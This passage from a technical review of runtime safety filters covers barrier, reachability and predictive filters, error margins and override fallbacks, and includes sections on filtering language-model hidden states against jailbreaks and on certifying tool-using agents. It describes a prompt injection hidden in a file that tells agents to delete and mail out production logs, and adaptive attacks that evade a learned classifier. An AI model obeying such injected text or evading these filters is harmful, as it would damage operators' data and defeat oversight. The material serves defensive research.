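The machine in the example obeyed a commanded speed at once, but a car's brakes affect its distance only by changing its speed. If *h* is the distance *d* to the wall, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the braking does not appear in the condition. Ames and colleagues note that in such cases either every action satisfies the condition or none does, so the filter cannot make the condition hold by changing the action.

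A better choice is the distance the car would have to spare under full braking, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If the car brakes at a rate *a*, this changes at the rate −*v* + *va*/*b*, and the barrier condition becomes

*a* ≥ *b*(1 − α*h*/*v*).

At the edge, where *h* = 0, the filter commands exactly the maximum braking available. At 20 m/s, the least restrictive layer starts braking at 40 metres. A barrier filter starts earlier, at 50 metres with α = 2 and 80 metres with α = 0.5, and increases the braking gradually from zero.

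A low α therefore works like a margin that shrinks as the car slows down. Unlike a fixed margin of 20 metres, it lets the car reach the loading bay 5 metres from the wall. With α = 0.5, the car can travel at about 2.2 m/s at the bay before the filter starts to brake.

School physics gives the formula for the car, but in general, finding a valid *h* is the hard part. Freire and Nicotra (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*, call it an open problem. They say many engineers use a plausible *h* that nobody has shown to be valid, tune it until it performs well, and let the program relax the condition when no action can meet it. Such filters lack the guarantee that is the main reason for using a barrier function.

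Their own construction starts from a backup policy, a controller known to bring the system to rest. They define *h* as the smallest clearance the system would ever have if the backup policy took over now. For a car whose backup policy is full braking, the clearance is smallest when the car has stopped, so *h* is again *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). As with any fallback, a weaker backup policy gives a smaller allowed set.

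### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* finds the largest safe set directly. Let *l*(*x*) be the clearance from failure at the present moment, negative in the failure states. The engineer looks for a value function *V*(*x*), the smallest clearance the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. With time cut into steps, it satisfies

*V*(*x*) = min{ *l*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(next state) }.

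The computer starts with *V* equal to *l* everywhere and repeatedly applies the right side of the equation until *V* stops changing. Each round extends the unsafe region one step further back from the failure states, much as Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm deletes states that lead to those already deleted. At the end, the states with *V* ≥ 0 form the largest safe set, and *V* also shows which action keeps the system inside it.

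The usual filter then applies the replacement rule, and the fallback takes over when *V* reaches zero. This filter intervenes in the smallest possible set of states, but it does not limit how far the fallback's action can differ from the policy's.

To do this calculation, the computer stores *V* on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points. A drone described only by its position and velocity in three dimensions needs 100⁶, or a trillion. If the surroundings change, the engineer may also have to compute *V* again. Using the finished *V* takes little computation, however, and Schoellig and colleagues note that it can serve as the *h* of a barrier filter. Such a filter has the largest possible allowed set and still slows the policy gradually.

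### Checking for a way out at every step

A *predictive safety filter* needs only a small safe set, called the terminal set, and a controller that keeps the system inside it. For the car, the terminal set could be all the states in which it is parked short of the wall. At every step, the filter looks for a sequence of *T* actions that breaks no constraint, ends in the terminal set, and has a first action as close as possible to the policy's command. It applies that first action and then plans again.

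If a safe plan can start with the policy's command, the first action is that command. As long as the model is right, there will also be a safe plan at the next step, because the rest of the old plan is still available and the terminal controller can add one more action at the end.

The horizon *T* limits how much the filter can permit. Stopping from 20 m/s takes the car four seconds. With a horizon of two seconds, the filter can find a plan that ends in a standstill only at speeds up to 10 m/s, so it holds the car to 10 m/s even when the wall is kilometres away. A longer horizon allows higher speeds but gives the filter a larger problem to solve at every step. This problem is still a quadratic program if the system has linear dynamics and simple constraints, but otherwise it is harder, and a solver may fail to find a safe plan that exists. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs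 less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy and accepts a command if that policy would keep the system safe afterwards. It therefore rejects any command that would be safe only if followed by a different plan.

| | Reachability filter | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before deployment | value function for every state on a grid | finding a valid *h* | a small terminal set and its controller |
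| Work at each step | look up one value | solve a small program | plan *T* steps ahead |
| What it minimises | the set of states where it intervenes | the change to the present command | the change to the present command |
| Freedom lost | all choice of action at the edge | states outside the set that *h* describes, and fast approaches to its edge | states with no way out within *T* steps |

None of the three minimises what overrides cost over a whole task.

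*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much computation prediction takes on a real robot. Its filter keeps a four-legged robot from stepping on phones, packages and cables as it walks among them. When a simulation predicts a collision, the filter searches for other places to put the feet. It runs three rounds of 512 simulated plans, each about 150 physics steps long, and one graphics card can do this three times a second. The walking policy runs at 50 updates a second, so the filter adjusts where the feet should go and leaves the joints to the policy.

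In simulation, a barrier filter and a reachability filter both changed the planned footsteps more than the predictive filter did, and the robot still hit more obstacles with them. But those two filters modeled the robot as a unicycle, while the predictive filter used full physics, so the test compares models at least as much as filters. The predictive filter also penalizes collisions heavily instead of treating them as strict constraints, so it gives no hard guarantee against them. With this filter, the simulated robot still touched an obstacle in about 30 time steps on average.

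### Bounding the chance of a needless override

A filter that searches for a safe sequence of actions by sampling may miss one that exists and then override a harmless command. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) limit this error in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*. Their filter predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to and draws *N* random sequences of further actions from there. If at least one is safe, the filter allows the command and stores the safest sequence as a backup. If none is safe, it applies the next action of the backup it stored earlier.

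They call the filter *ε-restrictive* if it overrides only when a random sequence has at most a probability ε of being safe. At ε = 0 this is the least restrictive filter, for practical purposes. To be ε-restrictive with confidence 1 − β, it is enough to draw

*N* ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + 1)

sequences. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶ that comes to 757. The reasoning behind such a bound is simple: if more than a tenth of all sequences were safe, 757 draws in a row would almost never miss every one of them.

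The guarantee depends heavily on where the samples come from. Park and colleagues tested a robot among obstacles, either spreading the samples over several separate escape routes or concentrating them around a single route, and counted the grid positions at which the filter intervened.

| ε | Samples | Overrides, several routes | Overrides, single route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
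| 0.1 | 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 0.01 | 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Taking twenty times as many samples removed less than 4% of the overrides, while drawing samples from several routes removed more than 18%. Both versions satisfy the same bound in each row, but the single-route version intervenes at about a thousand more positions. In a separate run, it also left the robot stuck before it reached its goal. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, the bound therefore can't measure in absolute terms how restrictive a filter is.

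They also tested the filter at a simulated crossing without traffic lights, where a learned policy controlled all the cars. They ran 100 test cases each with three, four and five cars. The policy alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 cases. With the filter there were no collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. It must have intervened in every case that would otherwise have ended in a collision, so the other 4, 9 and 23 interventions were unnecessary. With five cars, that is about three in five interventions. In each unnecessary intervention, a collision-free continuation existed, since the policy alone avoided a collision, but the filter failed to find it. The tenfold bound on ε doesn't rule this out, because a continuation that random sampling hits less than a tenth of the time may be the one a capable policy would choose.

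### Barrier filters for language models

One way to use barrier functions with a language model is to place an ordinary barrier filter between the model and a machine it commands. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, treats this as the core mechanism for overriding such commands. The state, *h* and the input all belong to the machine, and the language model is a policy like any other.

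The more ambitious use is to filter text generation itself, which first requires deciding what each term in the barrier condition stands for. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes one approach, in which the filter controls a single extra token (a unit of text) placed before the prompt. The state is the model's internal representation of all the tokens, and a classifier that scores the text's toxicity supplies *h*. Time is depth in the network, so the state changes from layer to layer. The main result is that a toxicity classifier gives a valid control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights.

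This result is weaker than it may seem because "almost every" applies to each state separately, so an engineer would still have to check the particular model in use, as Singh and colleagues, who build on the same approach, point out. The theory also treats the layers as continuous and leaves out the random choice of each next word. Singh and colleagues tested the plain barrier filter on a toy model with two tokens, in which *h* could be at most 0.5. In 150 runs, *h* never fell below zero, but in half of them it came down to 0.080 or less. They therefore propose a version with a strict margin, though they make no claims about deployed language models.

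Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, applied the idea to working models. In their method, BarrierSteer, the state is the model's hidden state *z*, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one of the layers. The function *h* is a small neural network trained to tell the hidden states of harmful responses from those of harmless ones. The input *u* is the change in the hidden state from one token to the next. When *h* is negative, the filter solves

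minimise |*u* − (*z*(now) − *z*(previous))|² subject to ∇*h*·*u* + α*h* ≥ 0,

where ∇*h* is the direction in which *h* rises fastest. This is the same quadratic program as before, with the model's own next step as the policy's command. The closed-form solution takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method, which searches for a correction by repeated small steps.

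Tran and colleagues trained *h* on responses to nine kinds of attack that try to make a model produce harmful text. They tested it on harmful requests not used in training, and on an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. They also measured how often the model refused harmless requests and how many school mathematics problems it solved. All figures are percentages, measured without and with the filter.

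| Model | Nine attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The filter is very effective against the familiar attacks and causes few extra refusals. All four models tested are small. Three remained as useful as before, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about half its mathematics score, so Tran and colleagues' claim that usefulness was preserved does not hold for that model.

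A larger α makes the car's filter more permissive but makes BarrierSteer stricter. Inside the allowed set, a larger α lets *h* fall faster. BarrierSteer acts on states that are already outside, where *h* is negative and α sets how fast it must rise, so a larger α means a stronger correction. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.001 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 57% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 28% to 77% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues used α = 0.01 for their main results, a value that requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token.

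BarrierSteer's theorem guarantees that the correction keeps a hidden state inside the allowed set, or moves it back towards the set, over a single step and under a simplified model of how the hidden state changes. The guarantee covers hidden states, not the output text, and it depends on how accurate the learned *h* is. The car's *h* follows from the physics of braking, so a positive value means that the car can stop. A positive value from BarrierSteer's *h* means that a classifier rated the hidden state as similar to harmless examples, and an attacker can look for harmful text that passes this test. On Gemma-2-9B, the nine familiar attacks never succeeded against the filter, but the adaptive attack still worked about half the time.

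## Deciding how much margin to add for error

An override layer with no margin is safe only if its model of the system is exact, because any error in the wrong direction takes the system past the safe limit. Designers therefore have to decide how much permissiveness to give up to tolerate errors.

### A car with weaker brakes than its model

The layer that starts braking at 40 metres stops the car just in time if the car is travelling at 20 m/s, can slow down at 5 m/s², and has brakes that respond at once. On a wet road, the brakes might slow it at only 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at √(20² − 2·4·40), or about 8.9 m/s. If the brakes also take half a second to respond, the car travels 10 metres before it begins to slow, leaving only 30 metres for braking.

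| Real braking | Delay | Speed at the wall if the layer acts at 40 m | Distance the layer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | none | 0 | 40 m |
| 4 m/s² | none | 8.9 m/s | 50 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10 m/s | 50 m |
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.6 m/s | 60 m |

If the brakes are a fifth weaker than modeled, the car hits the wall at almost half its initial speed, so a modest error in the model can still cause a serious crash.

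The more conservative layer, which brakes at 60 metres, has exactly the margin needed to cover both errors. If a designer knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² and respond within half a second, it is also the least restrictive layer that is safe at this speed. The designer can find this margin by doing the same stopping-distance calculation with ranges instead of single numbers.

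The calculation also shows that the margin should increase with speed. At speed *v* it is 0.5*v* + 0.025*v*², which gives 20 metres at 20 m/s but only 1.1 metres at 2 m/s, so the car can still creep up to the loading bay.

Sensor errors need a margin too. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the lowest safety value among all the states the system could be in, given the estimator's possible errors. This has the same effect as making the obstacle larger. If the car's distance reading can be wrong by 1 metre and its speed reading by 0.5 m/s, the layer must act as if the wall were 1 metre nearer and the car 0.5 m/s faster. That raises the 60 metres to about 64.

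Adding up worst cases can be wasteful, because the weakest brakes, the longest delay and the largest sensor errors may rarely coincide. European railways instead estimate how such errors combine. The European Train Control System brakes a train automatically if it exceeds a calculated speed curve. *Computation of the safe emergency braking deceleration for trains operated by ETCS/ERTMS* (Meyer, Chavagnat and Bourgeteau, 2011) starts from a safety target and uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the errors at random many times, to find how much braking the system can rely on. The braking-distance tool provided by ERA, the EU's railway agency, takes a correction factor from such a calculation. It also accepts national values for the confidence required of the emergency brake and the weight given to the grip between wheel and rail (ERA, 2022), so the same train can have different margins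 in different countries.

### A drift towards the edge

A barrier filter slows the system well before the edge, so it may seem to have a margin already. A small constant error is enough to show that it doesn't. Take the machine whose distance *x* to the edge changes at the commanded speed *u*, with the rule *u* ≥ −α*x*, and suppose that a slope also pushes it towards the edge at 0.1 m/s:

d*x*/d*t* = *u* − 0.1.

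If the policy always heads for the edge, the filter ends up commanding *u* = −α*x*. The machine comes to rest at *x* = −0.1/α, where −α*x* − 0.1 = 0. With α = 0.5 that is 0.2 metres outside the allowed set, and with α = 2 it is 0.05 metres outside. The more permissive setting has the smaller violation because a larger α also makes the filter push back harder once the machine is outside.

To remove the violation, the designer adds the drift to the right side of the rule:

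*u* ≥ −α*x* + 0.1.

Now d*x*/d*t* ≥ −α*x*, which is the original barrier condition, and the machine stays inside. If the drift later disappears, the machine stops 0.1/α short of the edge, which is 0.2 metres for α = 0.5 and 0.05 metres for α = 2. The correction therefore keeps the machine out of a strip exactly as wide as the violation it prevents, but only when the drift is absent. While the drift lasts, the policy can still bring the machine arbitrarily close to the edge.

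Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended the theory to systems whose equations of motion differ from the model. One way to allow for the difference is a *robust control barrier function*, which Hobbs and colleagues define for a system with a disturbance *w*. The rate of change of *h* gains a term:

d*h*/d*t* = *r* + *q*·*u* + *p*·*w*,

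where *p* measures how strongly the disturbance affects *h*. In every allowed state, some command must satisfy

*r* + *q*·*u* + *p*·*w* ≥ −α*h*

for every *w* that the designer considers possible. If the disturbance can point in any direction but is never larger than *W*, the worst case is −|*p*|*W*, so the filter enforces

*r* + *q*·*u* ≥ −α*h* + |*p*|*W*.

For the drifting machine, |*p*|*W* is 0.1. The condition is still linear in *u*, so the filter still solves a small quadratic program. However, the filter restricts the policy at every step as if the worst disturbance were occurring, even in calm conditions, and if *W* is too large there may be no command that satisfies the condition.

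### When the size of the error is unknown

The robust condition needs a bound on the disturbance. A designer who has none can aim for *input-to-state safety*, which guarantees that a limited disturbance causes only a limited violation. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, the system stays where

*h*(*x*) ≥ −*s*(δ),

and the permitted violation *s*(δ) grows with δ and is zero when δ is zero.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, study disturbances that add to the command, such as an actuator that delivers slightly more or less than the filter ordered. They strengthen the barrier condition to

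*r* + *q*·*u* ≥ −α*h* + |*q*|²/ε₀,

where the designer chooses the positive number ε₀. The disturbance can lower the rate of change of *h* by at most |*q*|δ. Whatever the size of *q*, the difference |*q*|²/ε₀ − |*q*|δ is never less than −ε₀δ²/4. So d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h* − ε₀δ²/4, and the violation can be at most

*s*(δ) = ε₀δ²/(4α).

The drifting machine has *q* = 1 and δ = 0.1. With ε₀ = 20, the extra term is 0.05, half of what would cancel the drift. With α = 0.5, the machine comes to rest 0.1 metres outside, exactly the limit the formula gives.

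A smaller ε₀ gives a smaller violation but pushes the system further inside the allowed set. In one of Alan and colleagues' examples, the disturbance swings between −3 and 3. Reducing ε₀ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the largest possible violation from 2.25 to 0.225, but makes the correction ten times stronger, which keeps the system well away from the edge even when this is unnecessary. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) had used a correction of fixed strength. Alan and colleagues instead let ε₀ increase with *h*, so the correction is strong near the edge and fades further inside. They applied this to a cruise controller for a heavy truck. A strong correction may still require more than a motor or brake can deliver, a problem that *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses.

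Input-to-state safety permits some violation of the allowed set, so the set must end before the point where disaster becomes unavoidable. If it ended exactly at the last point where the car can stop, even a violation of 10 centimetres would mean a crash. The designer still needs a margin of at least *s*(δ), and choosing it requires some estimate of δ. The method limits the damage if that estimate is too low.

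### A strict margin for generated text

Singh and colleagues tested how much protection a margin gives in their small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Here *h* is a toxicity limit minus the toxicity score of the text. Their filter must keep *h* above a margin of 0.1 and bring it back to 0.3 whenever it falls below that. To do this they use the function

*V*(*h*) = log(*h*/(*h* − 0.1)),

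which grows without limit as *h* approaches 0.1, and require *V* to shrink towards its value at 0.3. While *h* is between 0.1 and 0.3 it therefore has to rise, whereas an ordinary barrier filter would still let it fall.

| | Ordinary barrier filter | Strict-margin filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the edge | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed the edge, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
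| Same, adversarial disturbance up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Same, adversarial disturbance up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The strict-margin filter stayed about four times as far from the edge but needed 56 times the control effort. It helped a lot against the smaller disturbance but much less against the larger one. *h* fell below the margin in 1.3% of the undisturbed runs, even though the theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the theorem assumes continuous correction, while the simulation corrects at intervals.

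The experiment is very different from a working language model. The transformer had a single attention head, the policy issued no commands, and the filter could apply corrections of any size. The ordinary filter also had no margin. If Singh and colleagues had set it to keep *h* above 0.1, it might have provided much of the same protection with far less effort, but they did not test this.

Their simplest result, which may be the most useful, assumes that the filter relies on a stand-in for the real classifier and that the two scores never differ by more than η. Then a margin of *m* on the stand-in leaves a margin of at least *m* − η on the real one, so the margin has to be larger than the error in *h*. Such a bound is hard to obtain for a learned *h* like BarrierSteer's, as the adaptive attack's successes suggest.

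### Measuring the error from an agent's logs

Agents that use software tools usually leave a log of each action and its outcome, from which a designer can estimate the error. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the agent's situation with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to files and whether a human has confirmed the change. Each combination of facts is a state. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, is always available and hands control to a human.

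For each state and action, the logs show how often each outcome followed. These frequencies are only estimates, so Baheri and Wei surround them with a *confidence set* that contains every list of probabilities differing from the estimate by at most

ρ = √( (2/*n*) · ln((2^*k* − 2)·*R*/*c*) ),

where they add up the differences over all outcomes. Here *n* is the number of times the logs show that action in that state, *k* is the number of possible outcomes, *R* is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and *c* is the accepted chance that any of the confidence sets misses the truth.

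With three possible outcomes, 100 pairs and *c* = 0.05, the radius ρ is 0.43 after 100 observations. Probability moved from one outcome to another counts twice, so the worst case can add half of ρ to the most dangerous outcome. A disaster that never occurred in 100 tries may still have a probability of about 22%. After 10,000 tries without it, that probability may still be about 2%.

The next calculation gives an upper bound on the chance of irreversible harm during the task. It works backwards from the end of the task, assuming that in each state the policy takes the most dangerous permitted action and the outcomes have the worst probabilities in the confidence set. The bound holds for every policy that takes only permitted actions, so the operator can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

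Baheri and Wei start with a layer that permits every action. They then forbid one action in one state at a time until the bound on risk is within a chosen budget, each time picking the action that removes the most risk for the least loss of usefulness. They measure an action's usefulness by how often a policy pursuing the task would take it. If they only counted forbidden actions, they could forbid the fewest by keeping the agent at its starting point.

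This *greedy* search always finds a layer within the budget, since forbidding everything except HALT reduces the risk to zero. Baheri and Wei don't claim that it finds the least restrictive one. With a risk budget, there may not be a single least restrictive layer, because two actions can each fit within the budget but exceed it together.

Baheri and Wei tested their method in a simulated file system, where the agent had to make a change in production after receiving confirmation. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. A layer that used the estimated probabilities without adjustment gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, so it forbade nothing, and an adversary caused harm every time. A layer that forbade every action seen fewer than ten times was safe but blocked 80.2% of the 96 state-action pairs. Baheri and Wei's layer was also safe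 and blocked only 4.2%, about four pairs.

They then put seven policies behind this one layer: the scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models. Each ran 150 episodes. In about a quarter of them, an instruction hidden in a file told the agent to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the layer, the policies caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With it, none caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes, so their average harm rate is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

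The layer did little harm to the better models' performance. Without the layer, the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 attempts on the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. The layer blocked all the injected deletions, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without it. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the layer refused an action, the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model never completed the task.

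These models are much weaker than current agents, but the bound holds for a policy of any capability if the list of facts captures everything that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact that records confirmation, a statistical test detected the gap in 4 of the 7 pairs it could check. The test can show that a list is inadequate, but it can't prove that a list is complete. If the rest of the history can shift the outcome probabilities by up to η in total, the bound rises by as much as *T*η/2 over *T* steps. In the file system, with ten steps, η = 0.05 could add 0.25, which is five times the risk budget.

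### How more data buys back freedom

Part of a margin covers real variation, such as wet roads, and part covers the designer's ignorance. Data can reduce only the second part. Baheri and Wei measured that part on a small grid with a forbidden block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk exactly. With a risk budget of 10% and logs of 12,000 episodes, the search produced a layer with a certified risk of 7.2%, but its true worst-case risk was 0.9%.

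With only 3,000 episodes, the bound for the same layer would have been 18.9%, so the designer would have had to forbid more actions to stay within the budget. With 120,000 episodes, it would have been 2.3%, leaving room to permit more. When the whole process was repeated on 100 sets of logs of each size, the average true risk rose from 0.2% with 2,500 episodes to 0.8% with 12,000, because the search used the extra data to forbid fewer actions. Every layer still stayed within the budget.

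The gains diminish, however, because ρ shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as much data. Baheri and Wei also fix in advance how many observations to use for each pair and discard the rest, which keeps the statistics valid. Their layer on the grid forbade 50.5% of the pairs, but would have forbidden 25.5% if it had used all the data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to machines with continuous motion. Its filter keeps a set of plausible models, all within an error band around the best estimate, and passes an action only if a backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards under all of them. The band usually narrows as the system completes more runs, so the filter becomes less conservative.

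Neither method provides much information about actions that the layer blocks. A blocked action never appears in the logs, so its confidence set never shrinks and the layer keeps blocking it. To reduce that part of the margin, the designer has to test the action where failure is harmless, such as in a sandbox or on an empty test track.

### Losing the stability of a good controller

A margin may also have to cover a problem that the filter creates. Flight engineers design controllers to remain stable even if the aircraft responds somewhat differently from the model. The *gain margin* measures how much stronger or weaker the response can be before the aircraft becomes unstable, and the *phase margin* measures how much it can lag. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a barrier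 filter can reduce both the gain and phase margins to zero.

In their example, the controller has a gain margin of 8.14 decibels, a factor of about 2.5, and a phase margin of 47.2 degrees. The system has two variables, one that behaves like a position and one that behaves like a speed, and the filter limits the second. Both margins are unchanged while the filter is inactive but drop to zero when it becomes active, because the barrier condition alone then determines the single command. The controller's feedback then has no effect, so nothing corrects the position.

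In simulation the system still reached its target every time, because the filter became inactive again once the speed was no longer at its limit. A brief loss of stability margins may be harmless. It matters more if the policy keeps the system at a limit for a long time, because the system's only protection against modelling errors is then whatever margin the filter includes.

Autenrieb and colleagues address this by having the filter change the controller's target instead of its commands, so the controller keeps working while the filter is active. The filter can still disturb the system if it changes the target too sharply, so they also limit how strongly it may react to small changes in the state. A larger α makes the filter more permissive but can also make its reaction sharper, which can reduce stability.

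This kind of filter needs a model of the controller, so it loses the advantage of not depending on how the policy works. It suits a system in which a learned policy chooses targets and a conventional controller carries them out.

### Sizing the margin from measured errors

If test conditions match those in use, a simple rule is enough. The designer runs *N* tests, records how far the system fell short of the model's prediction in each, and sorts the results. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses the standard formula for such data, which picks the value in position

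⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉,

counting from the smallest. A new test will exceed this value with a probability of at most *a*. With 99 tests and *a* = 5%, the margin is the 95th value, and with *a* = 1% it is the largest of the 99. Fewer tests than that cannot support a figure of 1% at all.

The rule breaks down when the margin itself changes the conditions. A smaller margin lets the policy move closer to the edge, where the errors may be larger than in the tests. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, therefore size the margin while the system runs. Their procedure has five steps:

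1. Start with a margin *m* that is known to be large enough, and enforce *h*(predicted) − *m* ≥ (1 − γ)·*h*(now).
2. After every step, record the shortfall, which is how far *h* ended up below the prediction, or zero if it did not.
3. List some smaller margins to try, and choose how often a shortfall may exceed the margin.
4. Test every candidate against the recorded shortfalls, and switch to the smallest that passes.
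5. Go back to a larger margin if conditions move too far from those of the test, and keep starting new tests.

For the drifting machine with ten checks a second, every shortfall is 0.01 metres, so with γ = 0.05 the smallest sufficient *m* is also 0.01. If the drift then stops, this margin keeps the machine *m*/γ = 0.2 metres from the edge, the same strip as before.

The test in step 4 keeps a score for each candidate margin, starting at 1. Suppose the designer wants to show that shortfalls exceed the candidate less than 10% of the time. In Trakas and colleagues' example, each step without an exceedance multiplies the score by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. The candidate passes when its score reaches 20. This takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances, and each exceedance adds about 12 more. If the true rate never fell below 10%, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most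 5%. This holds however often the designer checks the score, so the layer can adopt a smaller margin as soon as it passes.

A pass shows only that the risk was low enough at some time during the test. Trakas and colleagues therefore test against a stricter limit than the one they need, which leaves a margin for the risk to grow later. To set that margin, they must know how fast the risk can grow as the state, the command and the disturbances change. Without that knowledge, step 5 has no reliable trigger.

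One test of the procedure used a simulated robot in a maze and limited the risk of an exceedance to 30% at each step. In this test, a barrier violation means the robot approached the edge faster than the rule permits, not necessarily that it collided.

| Margin | Average size, as a share of the largest | Time to finish | Barrier violations | Runs that broke the risk limit at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
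| None | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% | not reported |
| Largest, fixed | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Trakas and colleagues' best variant | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

The procedure halved the margin and recovered more than half of the time lost to the largest margin. Quantile tracking, which meets the limit only on average over time, was about as fast, but its margin was often too small when it was needed. Adaptive conformal inference broke the limit at some point in 99.5% of runs. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses this technique to adjust when a learned filter takes over from the policy, and it also controls only the long-run average.

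A limit of 30% per step guarantees almost nothing about a whole run. With the settings in the last row, Trakas and colleagues' bound on the chance of leaving the safe set reaches 100% five steps after a smaller margin could first be used. To keep the chance of any exceedance in a run below 1%, the limit per step must be about 1% divided by the number of steps. Showing this with 95% confidence takes an exceedance-free test about 300 times as long as the run, which for a one-hour run is 300 hours in unchanged conditions. If the designer can't test for that long, the margin has to come from known physical limits, like the car's 60 metres.

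## Choosing what happens after an override

An override layer will sometimes reject an action, no matter how wide the margin is. The designer has to choose what happens next, and there are five main options.

| Option | What the layer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | ends the task | stopping is safe |
| Ask again | refuses and waits for another proposal | there is time, and the policy will propose something better |
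| Fallback | runs a stored action or controller | the fallback works from the present state |
| Nearest safe action | changes the command as little as possible | somebody has defined "nearest" |
| Hand over | lets a person decide | the person is paying attention |

Designers often combine these fallbacks. For example, a layer over a coding agent may refuse a few times and then call a person. The choice of fallback largely determines how intrusive the layer is. It also determines how early the layer has to act, because a layer with a strong fallback can wait longer before overriding the policy.

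### A room where the agent keeps asking

Gu and Zhu use an example that can be worked by hand to show how a permissive layer can be more intrusive than a stricter one. An agent can finish its task directly or through a "room". The room is safe, but inside it the agent may propose a forbidden action, perhaps because of an injected instruction. At the start, the agent proposes entering the room with probability *a* and otherwise proposes the direct route. In the room, it proposes the forbidden action with probability *b* and otherwise leaves, which finishes the task. After a refusal, the model runs again and proposes again with the same probabilities.

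The least restrictive supervisor lets the agent into the room and refuses only the forbidden action. The first proposal always goes through, at a cost of one model call. With probability *a* the agent is then in the room, where each call gets it out with probability 1 − *b*, so leaving takes 1/(1 − *b*) calls on average. The expected total is

1 + *a*/(1 − *b*).

A stricter supervisor closes the room. Each call then finishes the task with probability 1 − *a*, so the expected total is

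1/(1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.5, the two compare as follows.

| *b* | Calls, room open | Calls, room closed | Refusals, room open | Refusals, room closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 2 | 49.5 | 1 |

As *b* approaches 1, the count grows without limit if the room is left open but stays at 2 if it is closed. At *b* = 0.6, closing the room reduces model calls but causes more refusals, because the route through the room takes an extra call even when the agent behaves well. A designer therefore has to decide whether to count model calls or refusals before asking which layer is less intrusive.

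Gu and Zhu show that no safe supervisor needs fewer calls per visit to a state than the least restrictive one. The stricter supervisor therefore saves calls only by keeping the agent out of a state where it would make many bad requests.

In practice, operators cap the number of calls, so some runs that need extra calls fail instead. With a cap of *N* calls, the agent runs out with probability *ab*^(*N*−1) if the room is open and *a*^*N* if it is closed. For *N* = 10, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, that is 19% of runs with the room open and 0.1% with it closed.

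### When to refuse a safe action

Gu and Zhu turn the example into a general rule. Let *J*(*x*) be the expected number of further model calls from state *x* under the best safe supervisor. Starting from the least restrictive supervisor, the rule refuses an action it would have permitted if and only if

*J*(next state) > *J*(present state).

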